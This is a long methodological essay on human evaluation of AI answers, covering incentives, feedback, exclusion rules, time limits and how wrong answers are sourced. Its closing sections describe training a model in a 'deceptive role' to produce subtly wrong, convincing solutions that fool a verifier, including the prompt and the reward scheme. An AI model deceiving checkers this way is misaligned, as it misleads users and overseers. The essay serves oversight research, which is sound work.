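In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants solved reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In one experiment with 450 people, about half received $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and also learned at once whether each answer was correct. When participants consulted the AI, those without pay and feedback followed its wrong advice 80.0% of the time and failed to follow its right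 advice 12.4% of the time. With pay and feedback, these rates were 57.7% and 7.8%.

Both error rates fell, so people did not merely become more suspicious. If we treat these as acceptance rates, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while c moved only from −1.0 to −0.8. However, participants chose when to consult the AI, so the puzzles behind the two sets of rates may differ in difficulty. Everyone in the treated group received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

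A bonus has little effect if people can't see how to earn it. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus, and this made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants could earn the bonus only if the model they had questioned later read one of their conversations, imitated their questioning and became at least 10 points more accurate. Correct verdicts did not count towards it, and nobody earned it.

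Paying people extra to solve problems themselves can backfire. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify distorted pictures while seeing an AI's suggestion. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. Another earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they chose to solve the picture themselves and got it right. A third group could earn an extra £0.06 for solving it themselves, but only where the AI was not confident.

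| | No bonus for solving | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Direct acceptance fell sharply, but some people only pretended to work independently. One wrote that they chose to solve pictures themselves even when the AI was correct, to get the bonus. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, but the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a gain of that size normally gives a t statistic of about 0.5, not the 5.04 they report. The accuracy gain could easily be due to chance, but the fall in direct acceptance is too large for that.

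### Feedback and learning

Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate, because they wanted to measure how well debate works when everyone plays it skilfully. Kirchner and colleagues never told contractors whether they were right, and limited each person to four hours to reduce learning and fatigue. Judges who get feedback resemble trained reviewers, while those who get none are closer to members of the public, who seldom find out which answers were wrong.

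Judges also learn from feedback how often the answers are wrong and in which direction they tend to err. This should move their threshold for rejecting an answer towards the one that suits the study's error rate. If half the answers in a study are wrong, judges will learn to be more suspicious than they should be with a product that is usually right. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* suggests, based on experiments with animals, that feedback within seconds may speed up learning.

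Judges' improvement with practice can be mistaken for an effect of the format. Suppose a judge's accuracy climbs steadily from 60% to 80% over 40 answers, whatever the format. If the first 20 answers are in one format and the last 20 in another, the second format will seem 10 points better. In their pilot, Kirchner and colleagues showed solutions in the order of the training rounds that produced them, and later described the results as potentially flawed. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had months of debates with feedback before the first consultancies, so learning may have made debate's advantage over consultancy look smaller than it was.

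Mixing the formats in random order spreads practice evenly across them, but judges can still carry skills from one format to the next. Someone who learns from worked solutions that the errors are usually in the arithmetic will look there in the next format too. Giving each judge only one format prevents this but requires more people. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single pair of statements, so no one had earlier items to learn from. In longer studies, researchers can compare the formats on each judge's first few answers as well as on all of them.

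### Deciding in advance whom to exclude

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as one that tells them to press a particular button. People who fail it have probably been accepting answers without reading them, so excluding them lowers the false acceptance rate. The result then applies only to attentive readers, so it is useful for choosing a format for paid reviewers but too optimistic for the public.

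Rules that exclude judges based on performance are riskier, because a bad format can cause the poor performance. Suppose each judge sees one format. 10% of judges perform at chance (50%) with format A, and 30% do with format B because it confuses them. Everyone else is 80% accurate. Average accuracy across all judges is 77% with format A and 71% with format B. If the researchers drop the judges who perform at chance, both formats score 80%, and the results no longer show the harm done by format B.

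Kirchner and colleagues dropped four contractors whose results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. This probably did little harm, since each contractor judged solutions from every version of the model and made over 200 judgements, enough to distinguish from chance anyone who was right more than about 56% of the time. With 20 judgements, a person needs 15 correct to beat chance at the 5% level. A judge whose true accuracy is 70% would miss that threshold 58% of the time, so the same rule would remove many competent people.

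Minimum time limits have a similar problem. Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. They published both rules before the study, so they could not choose them to suit the results. The time limit was reasonable for long conversations with a model, but in a comparison of formats it could remove the people whom a quick, clear format had helped the most.

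Some rules for excluding data do not depend on how people judge. For example, Marcoccia and colleagues kept only the first submission when the same Prolific account appeared twice, which should not favour either kind of error. For every other rule, researchers should report how many judges it removed from each format and give both error rates with and without those judges. Recchia and colleagues recruited replacements until they had 192 people again, which restores the sample size but not the original mix of people.

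## Setting a time limit

Researchers have given judges from 6 seconds for a news headline to 10 minutes for a computer program. Wen and colleagues set the 10-minute limit and also used a shorter one. The time limit determines how much of an answer people can check, so it can also determine which format performs better.

One purpose of a time limit is to stop judges from working out the answer themselves. In the maths study by Zhu and colleagues, students did well even without justifications, and they had 45–50 minutes for 16 answers, or about three minutes each. With less time, they would have had to rely more on what the AI showed them.

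A limit can also imitate the time pressure of real oversight. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that an AI may produce a literature review or data analysis within moments, while a checker may have to read the original sources or repeat the analysis. How long checking takes depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, what the checker knows and what is at stake, so a 45-second limit imitates only one kind of hurried checking.

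The most ambitious use of a time limit is to make a capable person stand in for a judge who is weaker than the AI. An adult with a pencil and ten minutes can check nearly any school maths solution, so testing that person would reveal little about overseeing a model that exceeds human ability. With less time and no pencil, the person makes enough mistakes that the format could affect their accuracy.

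### Why a hurried judge differs from a weak one

Psychologists often describe quick two-way choices with the diffusion decision model, which *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* examines. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence until the total crosses a threshold for one response. The drift rate is how efficiently they collect evidence, and the threshold is how much they require before deciding. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* found that people's accuracy rose with both, so a low score can come from inefficient judging or from deciding too soon. A time limit makes able people decide sooner without removing their knowledge.

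When testing a format, a hurried expert and an unhurried novice can accept the same share of wrong solutions for different reasons. In an invented example, each solution has ten steps and one error, which is equally likely to be in any step. The expert has time to read only six steps, catches any error in them and otherwise accepts the solution. The novice reads all ten steps but recognises only 60% of errors. Both accept 40% of the wrong solutions.

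| Format | Hurried expert accepts | Unhurried novice accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten steps | 40% | 40% |
| Same solution condensed to six steps | 0% | 40% |
| Ten steps with explanatory notes | 50% | 20% |

The notes let the novice recognise 80% of errors, but they slow the expert, who gets through only five steps. Condensing the solution helps only the expert. The condensed version would therefore do better in a study with hurried experts, and the notes would do better in a study with novices, even though both groups started with the same accuracy.

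In some tasks, a time limit seems to reduce ability without changing bias. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 people judged 32 news headlines, half of them false. Some had 6 seconds per headline and the others had no time limit. The limit lowered discrimination (d′) from 1.44 to 1.17, while response bias (c) stayed about the same (+0.39 without the limit and +0.34 with it). But unlike the judges in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, these people had no AI solution to accept when time ran out.

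### The 45-second experiment

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are easy for a small AI model to check are also easier for people to check. They compared solutions to school maths problems from three versions of a model. The first had only light training on maths. The second was the same model after training that rewarded only correct final answers. The third was trained in rounds against a much smaller verifier model, with rewards for solutions that were correct and that the verifier scored highly.

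The 75 contractors judged randomly assigned solutions and had 45 seconds for each. Every contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so anyone who accepted everything would have scored 50%. Excluding the four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements.

| Source of the solutions | Correct answers by the model | Judges' accuracy and speed |
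|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Fewest | Good |
| Trained only for correct answers | Most | Less accurate and slower as training went on |
| Trained against the small verifier | In between | Improved over the rounds and ended level with the starting model |

Training only for correct answers made the solutions harder to judge, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. Training against the verifier kept solutions as easy to check as the starting model's and improved accuracy considerably, though by less than training only for correctness did. Kirchner and colleagues call that shortfall a "legibility tax".

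The researchers also dropped every problem for which the model's 128 solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which was about a third of the problems in each round. This prevents judges from using a problem's difficulty as a clue, because a hard problem is as likely to come with a correct solution as with an incorrect one.

However, a stronger model solves more problems on every attempt, and the rule drops those problems. If the researchers applied the rule to each version of the model separately, judges saw the stronger versions' work on harder problems, which could explain some of the judges' lower accuracy after training for correctness. Comparing the versions only on problems where all of them produced both a right and a wrong solution would rule out this explanation.

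### Long solutions under a fixed limit

The model trained only for correct answers began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible. Both changes would lower judges' accuracy under a 45-second limit, but only the second makes the reasoning harder to follow.

Judges had to skim even the frog problem to finish it within 45 seconds. The problem and its solution come to about 270 words and numbers, which take more than a minute to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. A judge who read every word would run out of time during the list of the animals' weights, before the final addition.

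Suppose a judge reads at a steady pace, catches any error in the part they read and accepts the solution otherwise. If the limit is L seconds and the whole text takes T seconds to read, with T longer than L, and the error could be anywhere, then:

false acceptance rate = 1 − L / T

With a 45-second limit, the judge accepts no wrong solutions that take 45 seconds to read, 25% of those that take 60 seconds and 50% of those that take 90 seconds. The longer solutions are no harder to understand, and with a 90-second limit the judge would catch every error in solutions of all three lengths.

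For a busy user, length is a real cost, and a format that people cannot finish checking in time deserves a lower score. The conclusion should then be that the format takes longer to check. To find out whether it is also harder to check, researchers could make the limit proportional to the number of words, or give an extra group no limit. (Length can sway judges even without a time limit, which needs its own controls.)

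Kirchner and colleagues also measured how long judges took, which rose for the model trained only for correctness. But they averaged only the times for solutions that judges labelled correctly, and judges had at most 45 seconds per solution. If a confusing format makes slow judges run out of time and guess wrongly, their times drop out of the average and the format seems faster to check than it is. Reporting the times of all judgements, and the share that hit the limit, would avoid this.

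### A pilot that mixed up training and the calendar

Before the main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues ran a pilot with ten contractors and a limit of one minute. Some of the solutions were deceptive, meaning that a model had learned to make them wrong but convincing. The contractors saw solutions from each round of training in order, over about a month. They labelled the deceptive solutions less accurately in the later rounds.

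The researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected these results. If the contractors were learning, their accuracy should have risen, so the deceptive solutions must have become harder to judge by more than the graph shows. If the contractors were getting tired or careless, their accuracy could have fallen without any change in the solutions. The paper's claim that people became worse at judging deceptive solutions depends on this pilot, because the main experiment did not include any.

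A growing tendency to accept answers could produce the same decline, as an experiment on checking faces illustrates. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) had 80 students each judge whether 200 pairs of photographs showed the same person, in five blocks. The time allowed fell from block to block for some students and rose for others, so comparing the blocks in order largely cancels out its effect.

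| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, judged correctly | 66% | 81% |
| Different people, judged correctly | 74% | 53% |
| d′ (calculated from these averages) | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| c (calculated, "same person" as acceptance) | +0.12 | −0.40 |

The students stayed about equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but they became much readier to say "same person". Someone who looked only at the mismatched pairs would have seen accuracy fall by 21 points and might have concluded that the later pairs were harder. The pilot's graph of deceptive solutions has the same weakness, because nearly all of those solutions were wrong. Only 15 of the 200 pairs were mismatched, so the students may have learned to expect matches. But Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier work that found a similar drift when matches and mismatches were equally common.

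Judges' choices do not always drift during a session. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people chose which of two texts seemed more human, and the share choosing one kind of text was about 46% in the early, middle and late thirds of their sessions. Comparing thirds can check for drift only if the conditions come in mixed order. In the pilot, the last third of the month was also the last third of training, so splitting the data by time could not separate drift from the effects of training.

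The simplest remedy is to present solutions in random order, as Kirchner and colleagues did in their main experiment. If solutions arrive in batches over weeks, researchers can include some from the first batch in every later one. Any change in accuracy on the repeated solutions must come from the judges.

### Two timed studies of debate

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used a time limit to keep judges from reading most of a text they had access to. The 194 judges, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long story from QuALITY. They could open the story for 90 seconds, although reading it would take about 20 minutes, and then had 30 seconds to finalise an answer.

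Some judges saw only the story, others also saw quotations that freelance writers had picked to support each answer, and a further condition added a short argument for each answer. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers in earlier tests, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

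The quotations helped, but the arguments gave no further benefit. If the judgements were independent, the arguments' effect on these questions would plausibly be between about 4 points worse and 1 point better. The true range is somewhat wider because the same people and questions recur, but a large benefit in this set-up is unlikely.

The time limit could have hidden a benefit of the arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length take about 40 seconds to read, almost half the time available, and judges could have spent that time searching the story. However, half the judgements with arguments took less than 57 seconds, so most judges had time to spare. In a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy hardly changed, and extra time helped most when judges had only the story.

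The pilot is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers introduced the longer limits in later rounds, when judges had more practice. In the main study, accuracy rose by about 4 points with practice, so some of the small gain from longer limits could come from practice.

In their follow-up study of two-turn debates, Parrish and colleagues raised the limit to 5 minutes and added counter-arguments. They chose the limit from a pilot in which the slowest quarter of judgements took at least 101 seconds on the arguments and 195 seconds on the story. These add up to 296 seconds, so the limit left nearly everyone enough time. Again the arguments made no significant difference. After the counter-arguments, judges under one pay scheme were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and 74.8% without. Under the other, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%.

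The effect of arguments may vary from judge to judge, so the follow-up alone, with only 16 judges, could not rule out a modest benefit. Across the studies, arguments brought no clear gain with time limits from 60 seconds to 5 minutes, so the time limit is unlikely to explain the null results.

A more likely reason the arguments did not help is that judges had access to the story. They could search the text and check quotations in context, so they were already right about 70% of the time without arguments. Judges could not open the story in the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, which found an advantage for debate. The arguments also differed, because writers in the single-turn study could not respond to each other. About a quarter of the judges surveyed in that study said that they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues also note that some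 of their questions were open to interpretation, with both answers defensible. The results are therefore weak evidence about longer debates, or about judges who cannot look anything up.

### How the limit can change the winner

People usually judge more accurately when they take longer, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. In an experiment described in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They were right 86.8% of the time without a deadline and 77.8% with one.

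Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, explains that accuracy measured at a single speed is only a snapshot of a curve. Researchers often describe the curve by when accuracy rises above chance, how quickly it improves and where it levels off. Applied to sensitivity, one such curve is:

d′(t) = M × (1 − e^(−(t − s) / r)), for t greater than s

Here t is the time allowed, s is the time before judges can do better than guessing, M is the sensitivity they would eventually reach, and a larger r means they improve more slowly. A format could change s, r or M. Heitz describes an experiment in which people with high and low working memory both started at chance and reached the same final accuracy, but the high group got there faster. The groups would therefore have differed in accuracy at an intermediate deadline but not at a long one.

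The numbers in the next table are invented. Judges check the same answers, presented either as a short summary (s = 5 seconds, r = 15, M = 1.4) or as a full worked solution (s = 15, r = 60, M = 2.6). Half of the answers are wrong. Judges use all the time they are given and have no bias toward judging answers right or wrong.

| Time limit | Summary: accuracy | Worked solution: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
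| 20 seconds | 67% | 54% |
| 45 seconds | 74% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 75% | 75% |
| 90 seconds | 76% | 82% |
| 180 seconds | 76% | 89% |

Results would favor the summary with a 45-second limit and the worked solution with a 90-second limit, and would show no difference between the two with a one-minute limit. Each result would be correct for the limit used.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found signs of such a change with real judges. In its second experiment, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the recommendation from the start, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. Half the participants had on-screen timers, including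 one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle.

| | Without timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first: time per puzzle | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| AI shown first: poor advice followed | 41% | 59% |
| AI shown after own answer: time per puzzle | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| AI shown after own answer: poor advice followed | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first follow significantly more poor advice, a category that includes second-best recommendations. Their overall score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, which suggests that they also followed good advice more often and had become more willing to accept advice in general.

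Swaroop and colleagues conclude that the two formats compare differently under time pressure, because the difference in reliance was significant with the timers but not without them. As in comparisons of experts and novices, that conclusion needs an interaction test. The gap between the formats grew from 5 points to 15, but the standard error of that 10-point change is about 8.5, so chance could explain it. The rise from 41% to 59% is better supported.

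### Alternatives to a single limit

Testing several time limits shows how accuracy changes with time. Heitz notes that three limits are enough to describe this curve mathematically and that five to eight are common. The limits should span the times people take when they have no limit, and they should come in random order, because a fixed order mixes the effect of the time limit with the effect of practice.

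Testing the same person under several time limits can still give misleading results. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers, and people kept up much of the faster pace after the timers were gone. The researchers then assigned each person to only one condition. This design is safer when judges can learn a strategy for coping with hurry, but testing two formats at three limits would then need six groups.

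Judges who know the deadline can plan for it, for instance by skipping to the last line of a solution. In the response-signal method, which Heitz describes, judges can't predict when they will be cued to answer. In a study of formats, a solution might disappear after 20, 45 or 90 seconds, and the judge would have to answer at once. This controls the time exactly, but judges may have to wait after they have made up their minds.

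Letting participants take as long as they want, and recording the time, comes closest to ordinary use. It also shows whether a format saves effort, which a fixed limit can hide. But people without a limit tend to answer once they are confident, so their data show little about how accurate quick verdicts would be (*Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem in psychophysical experiments*).

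Recorded times cannot fill that gap, because a judge may take a long time out of care or because the answer is hard. Slower people were more accurate in the study of individual differences in speed and accuracy (a correlation of 0.57), but Parrish and colleagues found no such relationship in their single-turn study.

A time limit for a whole set of answers is closer to how a reviewer works through a queue than a limit for each answer. Fysh and Bindemann gave students a target average time per pair of photographs, from 10 seconds down to 2, and a gauge showed whether they were on schedule. The students could spend longer on a difficult pair if they made up the time elsewhere. They worked at about the same speed with targets of 10, 8 and 6 seconds, and their sensitivity was significantly lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10.

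Setting a single time limit for a whole set of answers favours formats that help people see which answers need attention. Suppose a reviewer has 15 minutes for 20 answers, of which 15 are clear and 5 are doubtful. With a good format, the reviewer might spend 20 seconds on each clear answer and 2 minutes on each doubtful one, using all 15 minutes. A limit of 45 seconds per answer allows the same total time but would interrupt the reviewer on the doubtful answers. The drawback of a single limit is that time spent on one answer leaves less for the rest, so researchers have to randomise the order and compare whole sessions.

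Researchers can also adjust the time limit for each judge. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* describes a test of attention by Draheim and colleagues that shortened the deadline when a person got at least 15 of 16 trials right and lengthened it otherwise. The final deadline was the person's score. For answer formats, this method would measure how many seconds judges need to reach a chosen accuracy. In the invented example, judges need about 55 seconds to reach 75% accuracy with the summary and 59 with the worked solution. To reach 80%, they need 78 seconds with the worked solution, and they never reach it with the summary. Which format does better therefore depends on the chosen accuracy.

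### Choosing the limit and counting late answers

A pilot can show how long people need, and researchers have used pilots both to create time pressure and to avoid it. Sultan and colleagues set a 6-second limit, just below their pilot's median of 6.9 seconds, to hurry most people. Parrish and colleagues set a 5-minute limit so that almost nobody would be rushed. If the formats differ in length, the pilot should include all of them, because a limit based on the shortest format will favour it.

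Studies also differ in how they handle late answers. Kirchner and colleagues asked judges to guess, Sultan and colleagues removed late answers, and Parrish and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong in the single-turn study. Suppose judges using a long format are 80% accurate when they finish in time, but 10% of their verdicts are late. The format's measured accuracy is 80% if researchers remove the late cases, 77% if judges guess at random between two answers, and 72% if missing answers count as wrong. A shorter format that every judge finishes in time, with 78% accuracy, would rank below the long format under the first rule and above it under the other two.

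## Choosing the wrong answers

A false acceptance rate depends on which wrong answers the judges saw. Every format looks safe if the mistakes are crude and useless if nobody could find them. Researchers use three methods to obtain wrong answers for these tests, and the rate estimates something different under each.

| Kind of error | How researchers get it | What the false acceptance rate estimates | Main weakness |
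|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Sample a model's answers and grade them | How often people accept this model's own mistakes | Formats end up with different mistakes, and errors in the answer key count as errors by the model |
| Planted | Edit a right answer, or ask a model for a "plausible but incorrect" one | How often people accept a known error in a known place | The errors may be easier to catch than real ones |
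| Adversarial | Select, rewrite or train wrong answers until a judge, or a stand-in for one, accepts them | How often people accept errors from a system that tries to deceive them | The result depends on how good the stand-in is |

### Natural errors

To collect natural errors, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, grade the replies and keep a sample of the wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues used natural errors in their 45-second experiment. They took at most one right and one wrong solution per problem from each version of the model, so the right and wrong solutions mostly covered the same problems.

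Researchers have to grade many answers to collect natural errors from a capable model. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, they have to grade about 5,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones. Some of those 100 may be right, because a mistake in the answer key looks like a mistake by the model. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of 1,000 questions. A model that is right 85% of the time will seem to make about 175 errors, and in about 15% of them the model is right and the key is wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time will seem to make about 49 errors, and the key is wrong in about 60% of them. Judges who accept those answers are correct, but researchers will count them as fooled.

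Questions chosen because a model got them "wrong" are more likely to have unreliable official answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected 319 medical exam questions. A version of GPT-4 had given a different answer from the official one on 80% of them. Two clinicians then answered each question with access to the internet, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Some of those questions may just be hard, and some official answers may reflect American practice, while most of the clinicians trained in Britain. The paper labelled all 97 as unreliable and excluded them from its results, a sensible precaution for any study that uses natural errors.

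### Filtering leaves the errors that are hardest to catch

Many products filter answers before showing them to users, for instance by discarding those with a low confidence score. The wrong answers that get through are the ones that look right, so a study that samples errors before the filter will underestimate how often users accept the errors that reach them.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with software that compares two photographs. The software gives each pair a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold, so raising the threshold makes false matches rarer. The researchers ran four commercial systems on nearly nine million pairs of photographs and selected pairs of different people that each system would wrongly match at various thresholds. They took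 the three highest-scoring, and therefore hardest, pairs from each of three bands.

The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one system, nine of different people and three of the same person, without a time limit and without seeing the software's verdict. They accepted 67% of the genuine matches.

| How often the software wrongly matches two people | False matches that people accepted | d′ | c |
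|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | +0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% (calculated) | 1.70 | +0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | +0.18 |

With the strictest filter, people accepted more than twice as many of the false matches and were worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The share of errors they caught fell from about 91% to 79%, although the paper's discussion describes detection as falling by more than half. In the strictest band, people's sensitivity (d′) ranged from 1.06 with one system to 1.44 with another, even though the four systems are about equally accurate on their own. The experiment used only 39 different pairs, so a few unusual faces could explain some of the gaps between systems.

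A stricter filter is still better overall. Among a million comparisons of different people, the loosest setting would produce about 1,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table people would accept about 88 of them. A setting of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 10, and people would accept about 2. With the stricter filter, people accept a larger share of the false matches but fewer in total. If reviewers miss a larger share of errors after a designer improves the filter, the designer should therefore not conclude that the format has become worse. Researchers comparing formats should test all of them with wrong answers that passed the same filter.

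### Planted errors

A model's own errors are hard to use for comparing formats because it makes different mistakes when it writes a program than when it writes a paragraph. If judges catch more errors in the programs, the programs may be easier to check, or their errors may just be more obvious. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which studied six ways of laying out a model's reasoning, planted errors for this reason.

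The researchers started with 27 problems whose solutions were all correct and chose nine, three each from collections of school maths problems, general reasoning puzzles, and questions that require combining facts from several documents. They put exactly one error into each altered solution and checked it by hand. The error was either a wrong calculation or a statement that contradicts the problem or an earlier step (a false premise). They could do this in all six formats for the maths problems and puzzles, but only two formats allowed a clean edit for the document questions. This produced 42 flawed solutions, 36 from the first two collections and 6 from the third.

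The uneven coverage can distort an overall average. Suppose judges catch 80% of the errors in maths and puzzles and 50% in document questions, whatever the format. The two formats with document questions would average 70% and the other four 80%, a 10-point gap caused only by the mix of questions. The study also reports results for each collection separately, and those are the ones to use when comparing formats.

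Planting errors also lets researchers control difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, planted four types of error (general, mathematical, numerical and in citations) at three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. The researchers made three flawed copies of each paper, each with one error of each type, so that every combination of type and severity appeared once across the three copies. They also kept a clean copy to measure how often a reviewer raises a false alarm. Spreading the 12 errors over three copies keeps the number per copy low, as in a typical paper.

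A study of formats could use the same scheme with human judges. If every error is blatant, judges will score close to 100% with every format, and if every error is subtle, they may score close to chance with every format. Using three levels of severity makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference between formats. The severity labels are relative to the type of error, though, so a "subtle" citation error may be easier to find than a "subtle" mathematical one.

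The simplest method is to ask a model for the wrong answer, as Irons and colleagues did for their questions about animals, but the results can need a lot of checking. For *FindTheFlaws*, researchers split expert solutions to 187 problems in science, engineering and finance into numbered steps and asked GPT-4 to corrupt one step and explain how. They reviewed and corrected the results by hand and kept 95. Among other things, they found mistakes in the original data and cases where GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the right final answer, so a study that grades only final answers would count them as correct.

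Testers who know where the error is can ask judges to point to it. A judge who rejects a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to the flaw was either lucky or is suspicious of everything. In Recchia and colleagues' tests of models, GPT-4o was about as good as stronger models at deciding whether solutions to graduate-level science questions contained an error, but much worse at identifying the error. Human judges may show the same gap, and testers would miss it if they only asked judges to choose True or False.

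Their collection includes five datasets in which experts have checked solutions and marked errors, and other researchers can reuse them:

| Dataset | Material | How the wrong answers arose |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 corrupted expert solutions, and the researchers revised them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4 made the errors by itself, and the researchers chose mostly questions that it got wrong |
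| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban | Models defended opposite answers to each question, and experts marked every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler |
| Python650 | 648 programs | GPT-4 inserted bugs, and the researchers kept those that it then failed to notice |

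The models behind these errors date from 2023 and early 2024, so their mistakes may not resemble those of current systems.

### Do planted errors stand in for real ones?

The best direct comparison of planted errors with a model's own errors comes from automated checks, not people. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studies a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers that fail its checks. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in answers labelled correct, 60 of each kind. The checks that used model judges withheld 70–90% of the planted errors. Using its overall score, the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself.

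The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the system had already withheld more than a third of those answers before anyone planted errors in them. Among the rest, the checks with model judges caught 70% to 91% of the planted errors, depending on the kind of error, which is still far above 43.7%. The paper recommends reporting planted and real errors side by side.

The difference probably comes from more than planting the wrong types of error. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to notice planted errors in tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku. For some models, the planted errors closely matched the natural ones in frequency. The models recognised planted errors well but were much worse at recognising natural ones. If the same is true of people, judges who practise on planted errors may not be ready for real ones.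 But people may differ, since the trained models may have picked up on cues that people would never notice.

Planted errors can also be easy to catch because they contradict the text around them. If someone changes 50 to 60 in one line of a solution and leaves the final sum unchanged, a reader can find the error without understanding the problem. The database study avoided this by running each corrupted query and having the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so the text was consistent with the error.

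### Adversarial errors and how to train a deceptive model

Testing with adversarial errors estimates the worst case, which is the soundness half of the definition of checkability. The easiest way to get such errors is to select them from a larger set. For Python650, Recchia and colleagues showed GPT-4 a large number of programs with planted bugs and kept 325 that it wrongly judged to be correct. Human programmers, who had to supply a test case that a rejected program would fail, caught about 98% of the bugs. In the medical set, a single clinician accepted about 56% of GPT-4's wrong answers. The subjects differ too much for a strict comparison, but the Python result shows that errors that fool a model need not fool people.

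A second method is to have experts rewrite the errors. For the graduate-level science questions, 20 validators, 17 of whom had a relevant PhD, received GPT-4's deceptive drafts. The researchers asked for errors subtle enough to convince a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. The validators changed 165 drafts and accepted 33 unchanged.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to produce such errors. They wanted wrong solutions to school maths problems that the small verifier model would accept. A single large model played both a helpful and a deceptive role, and its prompt told it which one to take. The deceptive prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, presented as a study aid, and warned of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. Training went in rounds:

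1. The researchers divided the problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the large model, so that the two never trained on the same problem.
2. They trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. In the first round, the solutions came from the starting model. In later rounds, the mixture also included solutions from the large models of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
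3. They trained the large model by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. They assigned the helpful or the deceptive role at random for each problem.
4. They ended the round once the deceptive role's wrong solutions scored as high with the verifier as the helpful role's right ones. Both models then went back to their starting state, and the next round began with a better mixture of solutions for the verifier.

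The reward depends on s, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the other solutions in the batch:

- If s is above zero and the solution fits the role (right for the helpful role, wrong for the deceptive one), the reward is s.
- If s is above zero and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −s.
- If s is zero or below, the reward is −1.

The deceptive role therefore gets the most reward for solutions that are wrong and unusually convincing. A wrong but unconvincing solution gets no more reward than an unconvincing right one, which stops the model from simply producing obvious errors.

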